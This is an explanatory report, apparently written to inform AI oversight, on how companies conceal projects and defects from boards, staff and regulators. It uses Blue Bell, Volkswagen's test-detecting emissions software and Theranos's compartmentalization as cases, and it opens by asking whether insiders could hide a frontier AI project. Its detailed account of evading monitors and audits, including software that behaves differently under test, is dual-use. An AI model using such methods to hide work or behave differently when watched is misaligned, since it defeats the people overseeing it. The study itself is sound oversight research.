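# How companies hide projects and defects from their boards and staff, and what this implies for a secret frontier AI project

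## What it means to hide something inside a company

Corporate concealment means keeping facts about a company from people who have a right to know them, such as its directors, staff, auditors or regulators. Engineers at Volkswagen concealed software that cheated emissions tests, and the leaders of Theranos, a blood-testing company, concealed how little its machines could do. Such secrets have lasted anywhere from months to decades. At a company that builds the most capable AI systems, a few insiders might train or use such a system without telling their board, their colleagues or a regulator. Whether they could keep it secret depends on how people in companies hide things and who usually finds out.

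### Who should know what

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board appoints a chief executive, who runs the business with a team of managers. In the United States, the chief executive often sits on the board too. In Germany, a management board runs the company, and a supervisory board with no executives on it oversees the management board. In both systems, the directors approve strategy, budgets and large investments, and they can dismiss the top executives.

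Board members see little of a company's daily work. *The Three Lines Model*, a 2020 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, describes the typical board member as someone who meets colleagues a few times a year and has another job. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, last revised in 2023) acknowledges that non-executive directors also lack the access to information that managers have. So most of what a board knows comes from management.

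Managers also rely on others for information. A chief executive reads summaries that department heads wrote from their own subordinates' summaries. Ordinary employees know their own piece of the work in detail but may know almost nothing about the rest. Compartmentalization means dividing work and information so that each person sees only what their task requires. Large firms often do this without any bad motive, but it can leave far fewer people who understand a hidden matter as a whole than people who work on it.

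Several groups exist to check on management. Compliance officers, safety staff and quality controllers are part of management, and The IIA acknowledges that they are never fully independent of it. Internal auditors are also employees, but their chief should report to the board, have free access to records and meet directors without managers present. This contact usually goes through the audit committee, a small group of directors who oversee the accounts, the internal controls and the auditors. The OECD recommends that this committee or a similar body also give employees a confidential way to report wrongdoing. Not every company has internal auditors, and no general rule requires them, according to The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026).

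A company's outside auditor is an accounting firm that examines its financial statements and gives an opinion on them. Under PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American audit standard on fraud, the auditor seeks "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or from error. Absolute assurance is not possible. Auditors rarely authenticate the documents a company gives them, and they are not trained as experts in forgery. If several managers tell the same false story, an auditor who does everything properly may still believe it. Auditors can guard against some deception by arriving unannounced to count the stock, or by checking that a stack of boxes is not hollow in the middle. But a financial audit covers only the accounts, so a faulty product is relevant to it only if the fault should change a figure in them.

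Regulators see what the law obliges a company to file, what their inspectors find on a visit, and what other agencies or informants pass on. They then usually talk to management. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, shows how much can stop there. The facts come from a shareholder's complaint, which Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, accepted as true for the purpose of deciding whether the lawsuit could go ahead. (Leo Strine was then chief justice of Delaware, the state whose law governs many American companies.)

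In July 2009 inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration found condensation dripping into cartons at the Texas plant and told Paul Kruse, the chief executive. In May 2010 they found condensation again, and a spider near the ingredients. Tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. The minutes of board meetings in those years don't mention listeria. They mention sanitation once, in September 2014, when a manager said that a recent outside audit "went well". Three people died in the listeria outbreak. The directors first discussed the bacterium on February 25, 2015, two days after the company began to recall products.

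A lower court had dismissed the claim against the directors, reasoning that Blue Bell did have controls and the shareholder was only complaining that they worked badly. Strine and the other justices disagreed because none of those controls reached the board. No committee dealt with food safety, and no rule required managers to report the results to directors. Boards have wide freedom to design a monitoring system, but they must at least "try", in the words of the ruling quoted by the law firm Skadden (2019). Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out that the duty also applies to privately held companies, as Blue Bell was.

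### Concealment, confidentiality and not knowing

Whether anybody at Blue Bell hid the test results depends on what "hide" means. In *Bringing Secrecy into the Open*, Costas and Grey (2014) define organizational secrecy as the intentional concealment of information "from actors by actors in organizations". Intention is the most important part of this definition, so somebody who forgets to mention a fact is not keeping a secret. But Costas and Grey add in *Secrecy at Work* that people can conceal something intentionally without planning it in advance.

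Their definition is deliberately neutral about right and wrong. It covers both a hospital that rightly keeps patients' records secret and one that wrongly keeps malpractice secret, and the two may use the same methods. To separate such cases, the rest of this report uses *concealment* to mean keeping a fact from someone entitled to it, whether by lying, withholding records or arranging work so that they do not learn it. *Confidentiality* means keeping a fact from someone not entitled to it.

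A person can be entitled to information by law, by contract or under the company's own rules. Because this entitlement varies from person to person, the same fact can be confidential toward a competitor and concealed from a director. Directors have about the strongest claim, since they cannot oversee what they do not know about. Staff have weaker and more disputed claims. An employee has no general right to hear about every project, but she has a much better case if a project endangers her or breaks a promise she relied on when she took the job.

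In other cases, the person who should have spoken did not know. A company can be ignorant of something its staff collectively know, because the pieces sit in different departments and nobody puts them together. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this structural secrecy.

*Wilful blindness* lies between ignorance and knowledge. Under the usual test, which the US Supreme Court gave in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Someone who knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and carries on is merely reckless, and someone who should have known of the risk but did not is negligent. In Global-Tech, a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha bought a French rival's deep fryer locally, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but its looks. It then hired a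 lawyer to check for patents but, to get an acceptable answer, did not tell him that the design was a copy. He found no patent on the fryer and wrote a reassuring letter.

Three invented examples put the definitions to work.

Suppose forty engineers at a phone company are building a watch in a locked laboratory. The project is confidential if the board approved the money and the other staff don't know about it. It becomes concealment from the board if the chief executive charges the work to the repair budget and tells the directors that the company has no plans for a watch. Nothing changes for competitors or for the engineers, who may well assume that the directors know.

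An engineer at an elevator company finds that a brake slips in hard frost. If she leaves the result out of her report to meet a deadline, she conceals it, and her managers don't know about it. If she reports it and her manager deletes the page, he conceals it from everyone above him. If she enters it correctly in a database that nobody reads, nobody has concealed it. The elevator is equally dangerous in all three cases, so an accident would be poor evidence of which one happened.

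In the last example, a bank director never asks why one trading desk makes such steady profits. His silence alone doesn't show whether he was negligent, reckless or wilfully blind. If the question never occurred to him, he may be negligent. If he saw a serious risk and did nothing, that is closer to recklessness. If he strongly suspected fraud and had the desk removed from the audit plan so that no one would bring him proof, he was wilfully blind. His failure to ask doesn't excuse the traders, who are still concealing their losses from him if they falsify their books.

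### Hidden projects and hidden defects

People hide two different kinds of things in companies. A hidden *project* is work that insiders deny or never mention, like the watch in the repair budget. A hidden *defect* or *loss* is in work that everyone knows about but that does not do what the company claims, as with the defect in the elevator brake.

A defect is in something that customers can buy or inspectors can visit, so outsiders can look for it with an outside test, meaning a measurement of the product or the claim by people the company does not control. A project may offer nothing to measure, but it uses money, equipment and people's time, and somebody has to account for those.

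*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a study of government secrecy that builds on the work of the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, calls a secret shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding something from them, and deep when they have no idea that there is anything to know. A locked laboratory is a shallow secret to the staff who walk past it, because they can ask, guess or complain. The same laboratory is a deep secret to a board that believes it is paying for repairs, and vigilance won't help the board if it doesn't know what to look for. A defect can also be a deep secret, as when the buyer of an elevator doesn't suspect the brake, although the buyer at least knows that the elevator exists. Pozen's measure of depth also includes how many people know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it, and these criteria are easy to apply to companies.

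Small hidden projects are common and often welcome. Many research managers don't mind them so long as people do their regular jobs. De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Prasad report in *Mining Underground Innovation* that 45 percent of the research and development employees who answered a survey at Ford had developed projects without a manager's consent between 2018 and 2021. They also describe how Tetsuya Mizoguchi, a Toshiba executive, kept developing a laptop computer after management rejected the idea. The laptop came out in 1985 and made Toshiba a leader in the field. Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014), in *Going underground*, call such work bootlegging and see it as an attempt to escape "the constraints of organizational accountability".

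The Ford figure is limited evidence because it comes from one company, and a manager who did not consent to a project may still have known about it. It suggests that a project small enough to run on spare hours and borrowed equipment can easily proceed without approval, but we can infer little from it about a project that needs a large budget.

For any case, it helps to ask who hid what, from whom, and how. AS 2401 describes most of the methods: withholding evidence, giving misleading answers, falsifying documents, and collusion, in which several people back up the same false account. Compartmentalization is also a method of hiding when its purpose is to keep someone from finding out.

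Blue Bell's board did not hear about the contamination. But the board can't be treated as a single person, because Kruse, to whom the inspectors had reported, became its chairman in 2014. Managers said nothing, and according to the shareholder's complaint, nobody expected them to report such things to directors. We can't tell from the complaint alone whether this was concealment or a shared habit of not asking.

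### Four dates

How long a secret lasted depends on which dates one counts between, and four dates recur in the cases that follow. The *start* is the day when someone who knew the fact first kept it from a person entitled to it. The *first objection inside* is the first time an employee or adviser protested to someone who could have acted. The *first sign outside* is the first measurement, complaint or report outside the company that did not fit its story, even if nobody understood what it meant. *Public exposure* is the day the central facts became public knowledge.

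A hypothetical maker of water filters starts selling a new filter in January 2008, and everyone believes that it works. In March 2010 two engineers find that it lets lead through in cold water, and they leave the result out of their report to management. A technician protests to the head of the laboratory in June 2012, to no effect. In September 2016 a university chemist publishes measurements that do not match the label. A newspaper prints the whole story in March 2018.

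| Counted from | Counted to | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Filter goes on sale | Public exposure | 10 years 2 months |
| Start | Public exposure | 8 years |
| Start | First sign outside | 6 years 6 months |
| First objection inside | Public exposure | 5 years 9 months |
| First sign outside | Public exposure | 1 year 6 months |

The top row makes an easy mistake by counting more than two years before March 2010, when there was a defect but no concealment because nobody knew about the lead. The other rows are all correct but measure different things. The secret lasted six and a half years before anything showed outside the company. Outsiders took eighteen months to turn a clue into a story, and an objection inside the company had no effect the public could see for five years and nine months. A writer could truthfully quote the bottom row to show that secrets soon come out, or the eight years to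 show the opposite.

Real records are worse than this, because the early dates are the hardest to recover. An objection made in a corridor leaves no trace unless someone wrote it down and an investigator later obtained the note. Even the recorded date of exposure can be wrong. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, collected the history of 1,099 enforcement cases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, and compared it with four databases that researchers commonly use. Misconduct usually came out in a series of announcements, and the databases recorded it an average of 150 to 1,017 days after the first one, depending on the database, according to the conference abstract *An Analysis of Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*. Treating those entries as the date of exposure would make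 frauds seem to have stayed hidden, on average, between five months and almost three years longer than they did. More than 150 papers have drawn their samples from at least one of the four databases, according to Karpoff (2017), in *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research*.

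## A secret kept by one department: Volkswagen's emissions software

Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cut their pollution during official tests and let it rise again on the road. The engineers who wrote the software and several managers above them knew what it was for, but regulators and customers did not. Whether the company's two boards knew is still in dispute.

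In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes a thirty-page Statement of Facts, which the company accepted as true and promised not to contradict in any proceeding. The statement is therefore strong evidence against the company, but weaker evidence about individuals, who did not sign it and appear only under labels such as "Supervisor A". Lawyers for both sides also had to agree on the text, and Volkswagen had good reason to care how senior the implicated employees were.

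### An engine that passed only on the rollers

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage people's lungs. In 1998 the US government adopted much stricter NOx limits, which carmakers had to start meeting in 2004 and meet in full with their 2007 models. Volkswagen had made selling diesel cars to Americans an important strategic goal. By 2006 its engineers were designing a 2.0-liter engine for these cars, the EA 189, in a project they called US'07.

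The managers in charge realized that they could not design a diesel that met the new limits and also attracted enough buyers. The cars could run within the limits, and did so when tested, but keeping emissions low had drawbacks for the driver. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, ran into this problem with a larger 3.0-liter engine for the same market, which cleaned its exhaust by injecting a solution of urea and water. Always injecting enough of it would have required more frequent service and a bigger tank, which meant a smaller trunk. In the 2.0-liter cars, Volkswagen's engineers came to suspect in 2012 that long periods of low-emission running put too much stress on the exhaust system.

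No one may sell a new car in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificates under rules at least as strict. For each model year, the manufacturer submits its test results and describes every feature that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Many of these features are legal, because an engine may need different settings to start or to avoid damage. A *defeat device* is a feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without a permitted reason, and the EPA won't certify a car that has one. The regulators therefore depended on the manufacturer to tell them what its software did.

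The official test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, so that every manufacturer can run the same test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to recognize that schedule and switch to a mode that satisfied the limits. The rest of the time, the software ran the engine in another mode, in which NOx emissions were sometimes 35 times the limit. An inspector who repeated the official test would have gotten a pass every time, because the test only measured emissions on the rollers.

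Volkswagen's employees hid the software from regulators mostly by leaving it out when they described the engine and its emission controls in detail at certification meetings. A company representative also signed a statement that the emission controls posed no unreasonable risk to health, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief". The American subsidiary's office in Michigan prepared the certification applications, while the engine's designers worked in Germany, so someone who had never heard of the software could have signed the statement sincerely. Prosecutors charged a former general manager of the Michigan office, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, but that doesn't establish what the other people who handled the forms knew.

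### Objections that ended in approval

Volkswagen's engineers took the idea from Audi, which already had software with two modes. On May 17, 2006, one of them described Audi's program in an email to colleagues in the Volkswagen brand's engine development department. The engineer called it "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it served only to beat the test cycle, and warned that in this form it could "absolutely not be used" for the American project.

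A supervisor in the department authorized the software in 2006, although some employees doubted that it was proper. That autumn, lower-level engineers escalated their objections with their supervisors' support. In about November, they explained the software's purpose and design to the head of the department, who decided to go ahead and told the people in the room, in effect, not to get caught.

The dispute returned in 2007, when technical problems split the team responsible for meeting the American limits. On October 5 the department's new head chaired an angry meeting about the project. He let the project continue, knowing that the cars could pass the tests only with the software. Six weeks later he sent colleagues photographs of himself with the governor of California, taken at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

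The first cars with the software were 2009 models, and a second generation that followed in about 2011 also had it. In about 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that these cars were getting stuck in test mode on the road. The cars weren't designed to run in that mode for long, and the extra stress on the exhaust system could explain the failures.

In July 2012 engineers took this theory to two managers in separate meetings. One was now the head of engine development, and the other worked in quality management and product safety, a department whose work included faults in cars already in production. The engineers brought a document that showed how the software worked, and each manager told them to destroy it.

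The engineers then refined the deception so that cars would not accidentally run in the cleaner test mode on the road. They made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognized a test. To help it recognize tests more reliably, they added a check on the angle of the steering wheel, since drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. Some employees objected again, this time to expanding the software, and asked their superiors to decide. The head of engine development approved the steering-wheel feature in about April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars, and mechanics installed it in older ones during routine maintenance. The company told regulators and customers that the update, in about 2014, would improve the cars, but it made the older cars less likely to run in the cleaner mode on the road.

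None of these objections stopped the software, although they reached people with the authority to stop it. The engineers took the early ones to the heads of engine development, who had a car to deliver and no other way to get it certified. If these managers had agreed with the engineers in 2006, they would have had to tell their superiors that the American project could not go ahead as planned. Nothing in the company's admissions suggests that anyone took the matter to the lawyers, the auditors or either board in those years.

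In 2012 the engineers went outside their own department, and the quality manager gave them the same order the head of engine development had given. Admitting the truth had become more damaging with every car sold. Dropping the software before the launch would have meant losing a product, but dropping it in 2012 might well have led Volkswagen to admit that several model years of cars already on the road were illegal.

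Nine months after joining Volkswagen in October 2011, the head of engine development was telling engineers to destroy evidence of the emissions software. Other people had chosen the software years before he arrived, and he could have exposed it as their work. His case does not fit the common explanation that managers cover things up to protect their own past decisions.

The form of the later objections may have mattered too. In 2013 the engineers voiced their concern and asked for a decision at the same time. Once a manager approves such a request, the engineer has spoken up, somebody senior has taken responsibility, and the work can go on. This is a guess, since the admissions do not record the engineers' motives, but it would help explain why a department with so many objectors kept improving the software they objected to.

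The secret also lasted through several changes of leadership. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's plea agreement, at least four successive heads of engine development for the Volkswagen brand took part in the deception. The first held the post in 2006 and the last still held it in January 2017. Employees of IAV, a Berlin engineering company half owned by Volkswagen, knew as well. IAV agreed in 2018 to pay a $35 million penalty for helping to design and test the software, according to the Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*. The total number of people who knew is uncertain, but it was almost certainly more than a handful, given how many engineers had built, repaired or complained about the software by 2013. As far as is known, none of them told a regulator for eight years.

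### From a road test to a confession

The first serious challenge came from a research organization rather than a regulator. The International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned West Virginia University to compare cars' emissions on the road with their emissions in the official test. The university's researchers tested three cars, using portable equipment for the road measurements. Two, both with the 2.0-liter engine, emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of NOx on the road.

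The difference between the laboratory and road results mattered more than the high road figure. A car may pollute heavily on a given day because it is faulty or climbing a steep hill. But if the same model does well in the laboratory and terribly on the road, something about the test itself may be making the difference. The measurements could not show what that was, and Volkswagen could offer innocent explanations.

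Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. CARB, working with the EPA, asked the company to explain them, and Volkswagen engineers formed a task force to prepare the answers. Several supervisors decided to keep hiding the software while appearing to cooperate. On April 28 the task force gave the quality manager a presentation that covered what Volkswagen might have to pay if regulators found out, including a fine for each car. In May a subordinate emailed the head of engine development about the emissions problem and its risks. He replied that he was in direct touch with the head of quality management, and wrote, "please treat confidentially."

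CARB asked increasingly specific questions, and the regulators ran further tests themselves. Volkswagen responded by proposing repairs and giving false explanations. At a presentation on October 1, 2014, its employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. For more than a year, each explanation gave the regulators something new to check.

Volkswagen's position changed because it needed new certificates for its 2016 models, and the regulators threatened to refuse them. Unlike a research group, which can only publish its measurements, CARB and the EPA could keep the cars off the market until they had a satisfactory answer. Volkswagen's managers asked for a briefing, which took place on July 27, 2015. On August 5 two employees met a CARB official in Traverse City, Michigan, and again said nothing about the software. On August 18 supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB the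 next day in El Monte, California. Under the script, the employees were to keep hiding the software and get the 2016 cars approved.

One of them disobeyed and explained at the August 19 meeting that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. No one from Volkswagen had told an American regulator this before. On September 3 the head of engine development formally admitted that there was a defeat device, but gave the false impression that he had not known about it earlier. The EPA made the matter public on September 18.

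The confession was only part of what exposed the software. Without the road tests, CARB would have had no particular reason to ask, and without the threat to the certificates, Volkswagen could have kept inventing faults to explain the results. The 3.0-liter cars suggest that regulators could also find such software without a confession once they knew what to look for.

In January 2015 CARB had refused to certify the 2016 versions of those larger cars until Audi confirmed that they did not share the 2.0-liter cars' problem. On March 24 Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this, and CARB approved the cars the next day. After September 2015 regulators no longer accepted such assurances. On November 2 the EPA accused Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche of using a defeat device in the 3.0-liter cars too. Volkswagen publicly denied the same day that it had installed any forbidden software in them.

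Audi disclosed the software in stages. On November 19 it admitted that the cars had three undisclosed emission-control features, and conceded under questioning that one was a defeat device. In May 2016 it admitted to further elements in two of the features, and in July it conceded that elements of two of them met the legal definition of a defeat device. In Pozen's terms, the larger engine's software had gone from a deep secret to a shallow one. The regulators now knew that Volkswagen hid such software, so a denial gave them reason to investigate further.

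### Destroying the records

On August 26, 2015, when disclosure was already certain, lawyers at the American subsidiary sent headquarters the text of a *litigation hold*, an order to preserve every document that might matter in a legal case. Headquarters did not issue its own hold until September 1. In between, an in-house lawyer in Germany told engineers more than once that a hold was coming and that they should check their documents. Several took this to mean that they should delete files while they still could.

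About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. At least two also asked people at the Berlin engineering company to delete theirs. On September 3, the day of the formal admission in California, a senior supervisor obtained a hard drive of managers' emails from a colleague's office and later asked an assistant to throw it away. On September 15, the lawyer told a meeting of 30 to 40 staff to keep new data on USB sticks and to save only final versions on the company's system, and only if "necessary".

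The deletions partly failed, because Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. It also reported the destruction to prosecutors and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. Without this work, it might be impossible to date the early objections. A preservation order protects records only if it takes effect before the people who fear those records hear about it, and at Volkswagen they had several days' warning.

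### What the boards knew

The Statement of Facts defines "supervisors" as senior employees below Volkswagen's management board, unless it indicates otherwise. The two sides adopted this definition only for that document, so it does not establish that the board was innocent. They acknowledged that the document did not contain every fact they knew, and prosecutors were still investigating individuals. Volkswagen does not admit in it that anyone told either board about the software before the scandal broke, but a company's silence on such a point is weak evidence that nobody did.

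In another part of the plea agreement, the U.S. Department of Justice calculated a higher fine on the ground that a high-ranking person in a large unit of the company "participated in, condoned, or was willfully ignorant of the offense". Volkswagen did not contest the calculation for the purposes of the plea, but did not accept it as correct. The wording covers three different states of mind, and a high-ranking person in a unit need not be a member of the company's board.

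The word "board" can also mislead here. According to the indictment the U.S. Department of Justice announced in January 2017, one of the six accused managers and employees sat on the management board of the Volkswagen brand. The brand is a unit of Volkswagen AG, so its board ranks below the company's own management board.

In May 2018 American prosecutors unsealed charges of conspiracy and wire fraud against Martin Winterkorn, who had been Volkswagen's chief executive and chairman of its management board until he lost his job over the scandal. A separate trial in Germany began in September 2024. It stopped after a few days because Winterkorn had an accident, and the court has since suspended the case because he is unfit to stand trial, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*, a news report from November 2026. Winterkorn told the court that he bore no criminal responsibility,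 and no verdict has established what he knew or when he learned it.

The civil cases don't resolve the question either. In 2021 Winterkorn agreed to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million over his role in a scandal that had cost the company more than €30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025). Rupert Stadler, a former head of Audi and Volkswagen board member, agreed to pay €4.1 million. People settle lawsuits for many reasons, so the payments are not admissions that either man knew about the software.

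Volkswagen's shareholders had to approve these settlements, and they voted without some of the facts. In September 2025 Germany's highest civil court struck down their approval of a related deal, under which the executives' insurers would pay €270 million. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the court found that Volkswagen had not told shareholders beforehand that the deal freed most other executives from liability. The court also sent the dispute over the two men's settlements back to a lower court, because Volkswagen had not allowed questions about their assets. In October 2026 a court in Celle declared the shareholders' approval of Stadler's settlement invalid, as n-tv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reports. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) puts the damage attributed to Stadler at about €300 million,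 more than seventy times what he had agreed to pay.

German judges are also unsure how much a company must know before it is liable for staying silent. Investors have sued Porsche Automobil Holding, Volkswagen's largest shareholder, for failing to inform the stock market about the affair. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice referred the central questions to the European Union's highest court, according to the law firm CMS (2026). One is whether the holding company must actually have known the facts, or whether it is enough that a properly organized company would have known them. Another is whether the holding company counts as knowing what its directors learned while serving on Volkswagen's management board. If proper organization becomes the test, a company could no longer defend itself against such claims by showing that nobody had told its directors.

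### The trials

Criminal cases against people below the board have progressed further than those against board members. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in the United States in September 2016. Courts in the United States and Germany have since sentenced former employees to prison.

The main German cases are in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters. In May 2025, after almost four years of hearings, the regional court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud. Two received prison terms of several years and two suspended sentences. An appeal is pending. Two more trials began in November 2025 and April 2026, and a fourth stalled in early November 2026 because one of its three defendants did not appear. That case originally involved eleven people, but prosecutors dropped the cases against eight in return for payments.

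The fifth and last of the large trials opened on November 24, 2026, with six defendants. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars. The charges concern more than nine million vehicles, far more than in the American case, and the court has scheduled over 150 hearing dates up to December 2028. The defendants are presumed innocent. Such an accusation extends responsibility to managers who did not write or order the software but, according to prosecutors, knew about it and let the work continue.

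Some of the concealment may have continued in court. Braunschweig prosecutors have opened 34 cases over suspected false testimony, and one defendant in the two newest trials is charged with false testimony as well as fraud.

### Dating the case

The American case is well enough documented to put a date on each stage of the secret.

| Stage | Event | Date | Time until public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
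| Start | Agreement to deceive regulators and customers, as Volkswagen admitted | About May 2006 | 9 years 4 months |
| First objection inside | Engineers take their objections to the head of engine development | About November 2006 | 8 years 10 months |
| First sign outside | Volkswagen employees learn of the road test results | March 2014 | 1 year 6 months |
| Public exposure | EPA announces the violation | September 18, 2015 | |

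The start date is the least certain of these. In May 2006 Volkswagen had no finished car and had not applied for a certificate, so it had not yet withheld anything regulators were entitled to. A stricter count would begin with Volkswagen's first false claim to an outsider. That had happened by November 2007, when the head of engine development was promoting "green diesel" in California. Counting from then, the secret lasted a little under eight years, and the engineers objected about a year before the concealment began, when stopping would have been easiest.

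The engineer's email of May 2006 might count as an even earlier objection, though it warned colleagues about one version of the software, and it's unclear whether any recipient could have canceled the plan. It's also unclear whether the hardware failures of 2012 count as the first outside sign. Customers could see that an exhaust part had broken, but that didn't contradict the claim that the car was clean. Only people who already knew about the software could tell what the failures meant.

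These dates all concern the 2.0-liter cars. The cheating on the 3.0-liter engine stayed secret until November 2, 2015, and Audi did not admit the full extent of its defeat devices to CARB until July 19, 2016, ten months after the 2.0-liter cheating became public.

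## Dividing the staff and controlling what the board sees: Theranos

Volkswagen's secret lasted for years even though many engineers understood it. The leaders of Theranos tried to keep most people from understanding theirs. Theranos was a California company that promised to run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, at 19, and became its chief executive and chair. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner, joined in 2009 and became president. They were its only senior executives from then until he left in 2016, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018).

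Holmes settled the complaint's allegations without a trial. Much of the other evidence comes from her criminal trial, which the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) summarizes. Prosecutors wrote the brief to defend her conviction, so it is one side's account, but it cites testimony or documents for its factual claims.

### Twelve tests out of more than two hundred

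Theranos began selling tests to the public in September 2013 through the drugstore chain Walgreens. It offered more than 200 tests, but its own device, the Edison, never ran more than 12 of them on patients' blood. The Edison could do only immunochemistry, which uses antibodies to detect a substance, and it handled one sample at a time. A newer machine called the miniLab was supposed to do the rest, but Theranos never used it to test patients.

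As the launch approached, Holmes and Balwani asked their engineers to modify other companies' analyzers to work with blood from a finger prick. The modified analyzers ran 50 to 60 of the tests. Theranos ran the remaining hundred or more on standard laboratory equipment or sent them to outside laboratories.

Carreyrou (2015), in *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*, cited a former senior employee who said the Edison ran 15 different tests. The better figure is 12, because none of the 32 trial witnesses, including Holmes, claimed that the device had run more.

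The modified analyzers needed more blood than a finger prick provides, so Theranos diluted the samples. This pushed the concentrations of the substances being measured below the machines' approved range. One former employee told Carreyrou that some potassium results were so high that the patients would have had to be dead. Theranos denied any problem with the potassium test.

The Edison also failed the company's own checks. Laboratories regularly test a machine on samples with known contents, and if the results are too far off, they should stop reporting patients' results until they have fixed the problem. Federal inspectors found that 29 percent of these checks on the Edison failed in October 2014, and that 87 percent failed for one hormone test in February 2015, according to Managed Care's *Federal Report*. Theranos kept using the machines anyway, Fortune (2016) reported. Mark Pandori,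 one of its laboratory directors, later testified that getting an accurate result on some Edison tests was like "flipping a coin", according to Dark Daily.

Theranos therefore hid both a defect and the operation that covered for it. The operation needed machines, space and staff. An investor's lawsuit alleged that the company also concealed its purchases of commercial equipment, according to MedCity News' *Theranos board*.

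### Who could see what

A company with a valuable invention has a good reason to divide its staff, because someone who knows only one part of a design can't sell all of it to a competitor. Holmes could always give this reason. Carreyrou's later book *Bad Blood* (2018) describes how she discouraged the engineers and the chemists from talking to each other, which left her as the only person with a full view of the device's progress.

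The company also kept its Edison machines in only one laboratory, in Newark, California. A second laboratory, in Arizona, used purchased machines to test blood drawn from veins, so its staff could do ordinary work every day and never see an Edison fail.

Holmes gave different visitors different tours. According to prosecutors, she deceived regulators in 2013 by sending them along a route that passed only other companies' machines. That summer she showed Walgreens executives a room in the clinical laboratory with rows of miniLabs, although Theranos used those machines only for research.

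At demonstrations, staff pricked a guest's finger and put the guest in a room with a Theranos device that seemed to be analyzing the blood. The device was actually running a "null protocol" while employees secretly tested some of the samples on commercial machines, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025).

Staff who asked questions could lose their jobs. Early on, the chief financial officer, Henry Mosley, told Holmes that the demonstrations were fooling investors, and she fired him on the spot, according to passages from Carreyrou's book in *Notebook Export*. Theranos used confidentiality agreements and lawyers against former employees. It also threatened to sue the widow of Ian Gibbons, its former chief biochemist, after she spoke to Carreyrou.

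These measures left each group with part of the picture.

| Group | What it could see | What it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and their doctors | A strange result | Which machine produced it, and how many other people had one |
| Walgreens | Too many blood draws from veins | How few tests the Edison could run |
| Inspectors in 2013 | Commercial analyzers | The Edisons |
| Arizona laboratory staff | Commercial analyzers testing blood from veins | The Edison's failed checks |
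| Newark laboratory staff | The failed checks and the commercial analyzers | Holmes's private promises to investors |
| Finance staff | Almost no revenue | How well the tests worked |
| Outside directors | Presentations by management | Independent data on the device |

Walgreens came closer than most outsiders to discovering what was wrong. Theranos had promised that fewer than 10 percent of customers would need a needle in the arm, but the share never fell below 40 percent. Walgreens tracked this figure, and in August 2014 it protected itself by cutting its target for the following year from 500 stores to 200, but it did not learn why the share was so high.

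The managing partner of PFM, an investment fund, got a similar clue when he went to a Walgreens for a test and had blood taken from a vein. Holmes and Balwani assured him that a Theranos device had still analyzed it.

Finance staff knew that the company had earned nothing in 2012 or 2013 and only about $150,000 in 2014. Late that year, Holmes was still giving investors a forecast of $140 million for 2014. Another employee, Daniel Edlin, knew that the army had never treated soldiers with the device, although Holmes had told investors that it did.

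So although few people could have described the whole fraud, many could have disproved an important part of it. A technician in Newark could have done so by comparing the laboratory with press reports. In June 2014, for example, *Fortune* reported that Theranos did not buy analyzers from other companies, because Holmes had told its reporter so.

### The samples from outside

A laboratory can report wrong results for a long time without anyone noticing, since patients and doctors rarely know the correct values. *Proficiency testing* is meant to catch such errors. Several times a year, an accredited organization sends each laboratory samples whose true values the laboratory does not know. The laboratory analyzes them and reports its results, and it passes if they are close to the average for its peer group.

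Federal rules require laboratories to handle these samples the same way as patients' blood, using their routine methods. Without that rule, a laboratory could run the examiners' samples on a good machine and patients' blood on a bad one.

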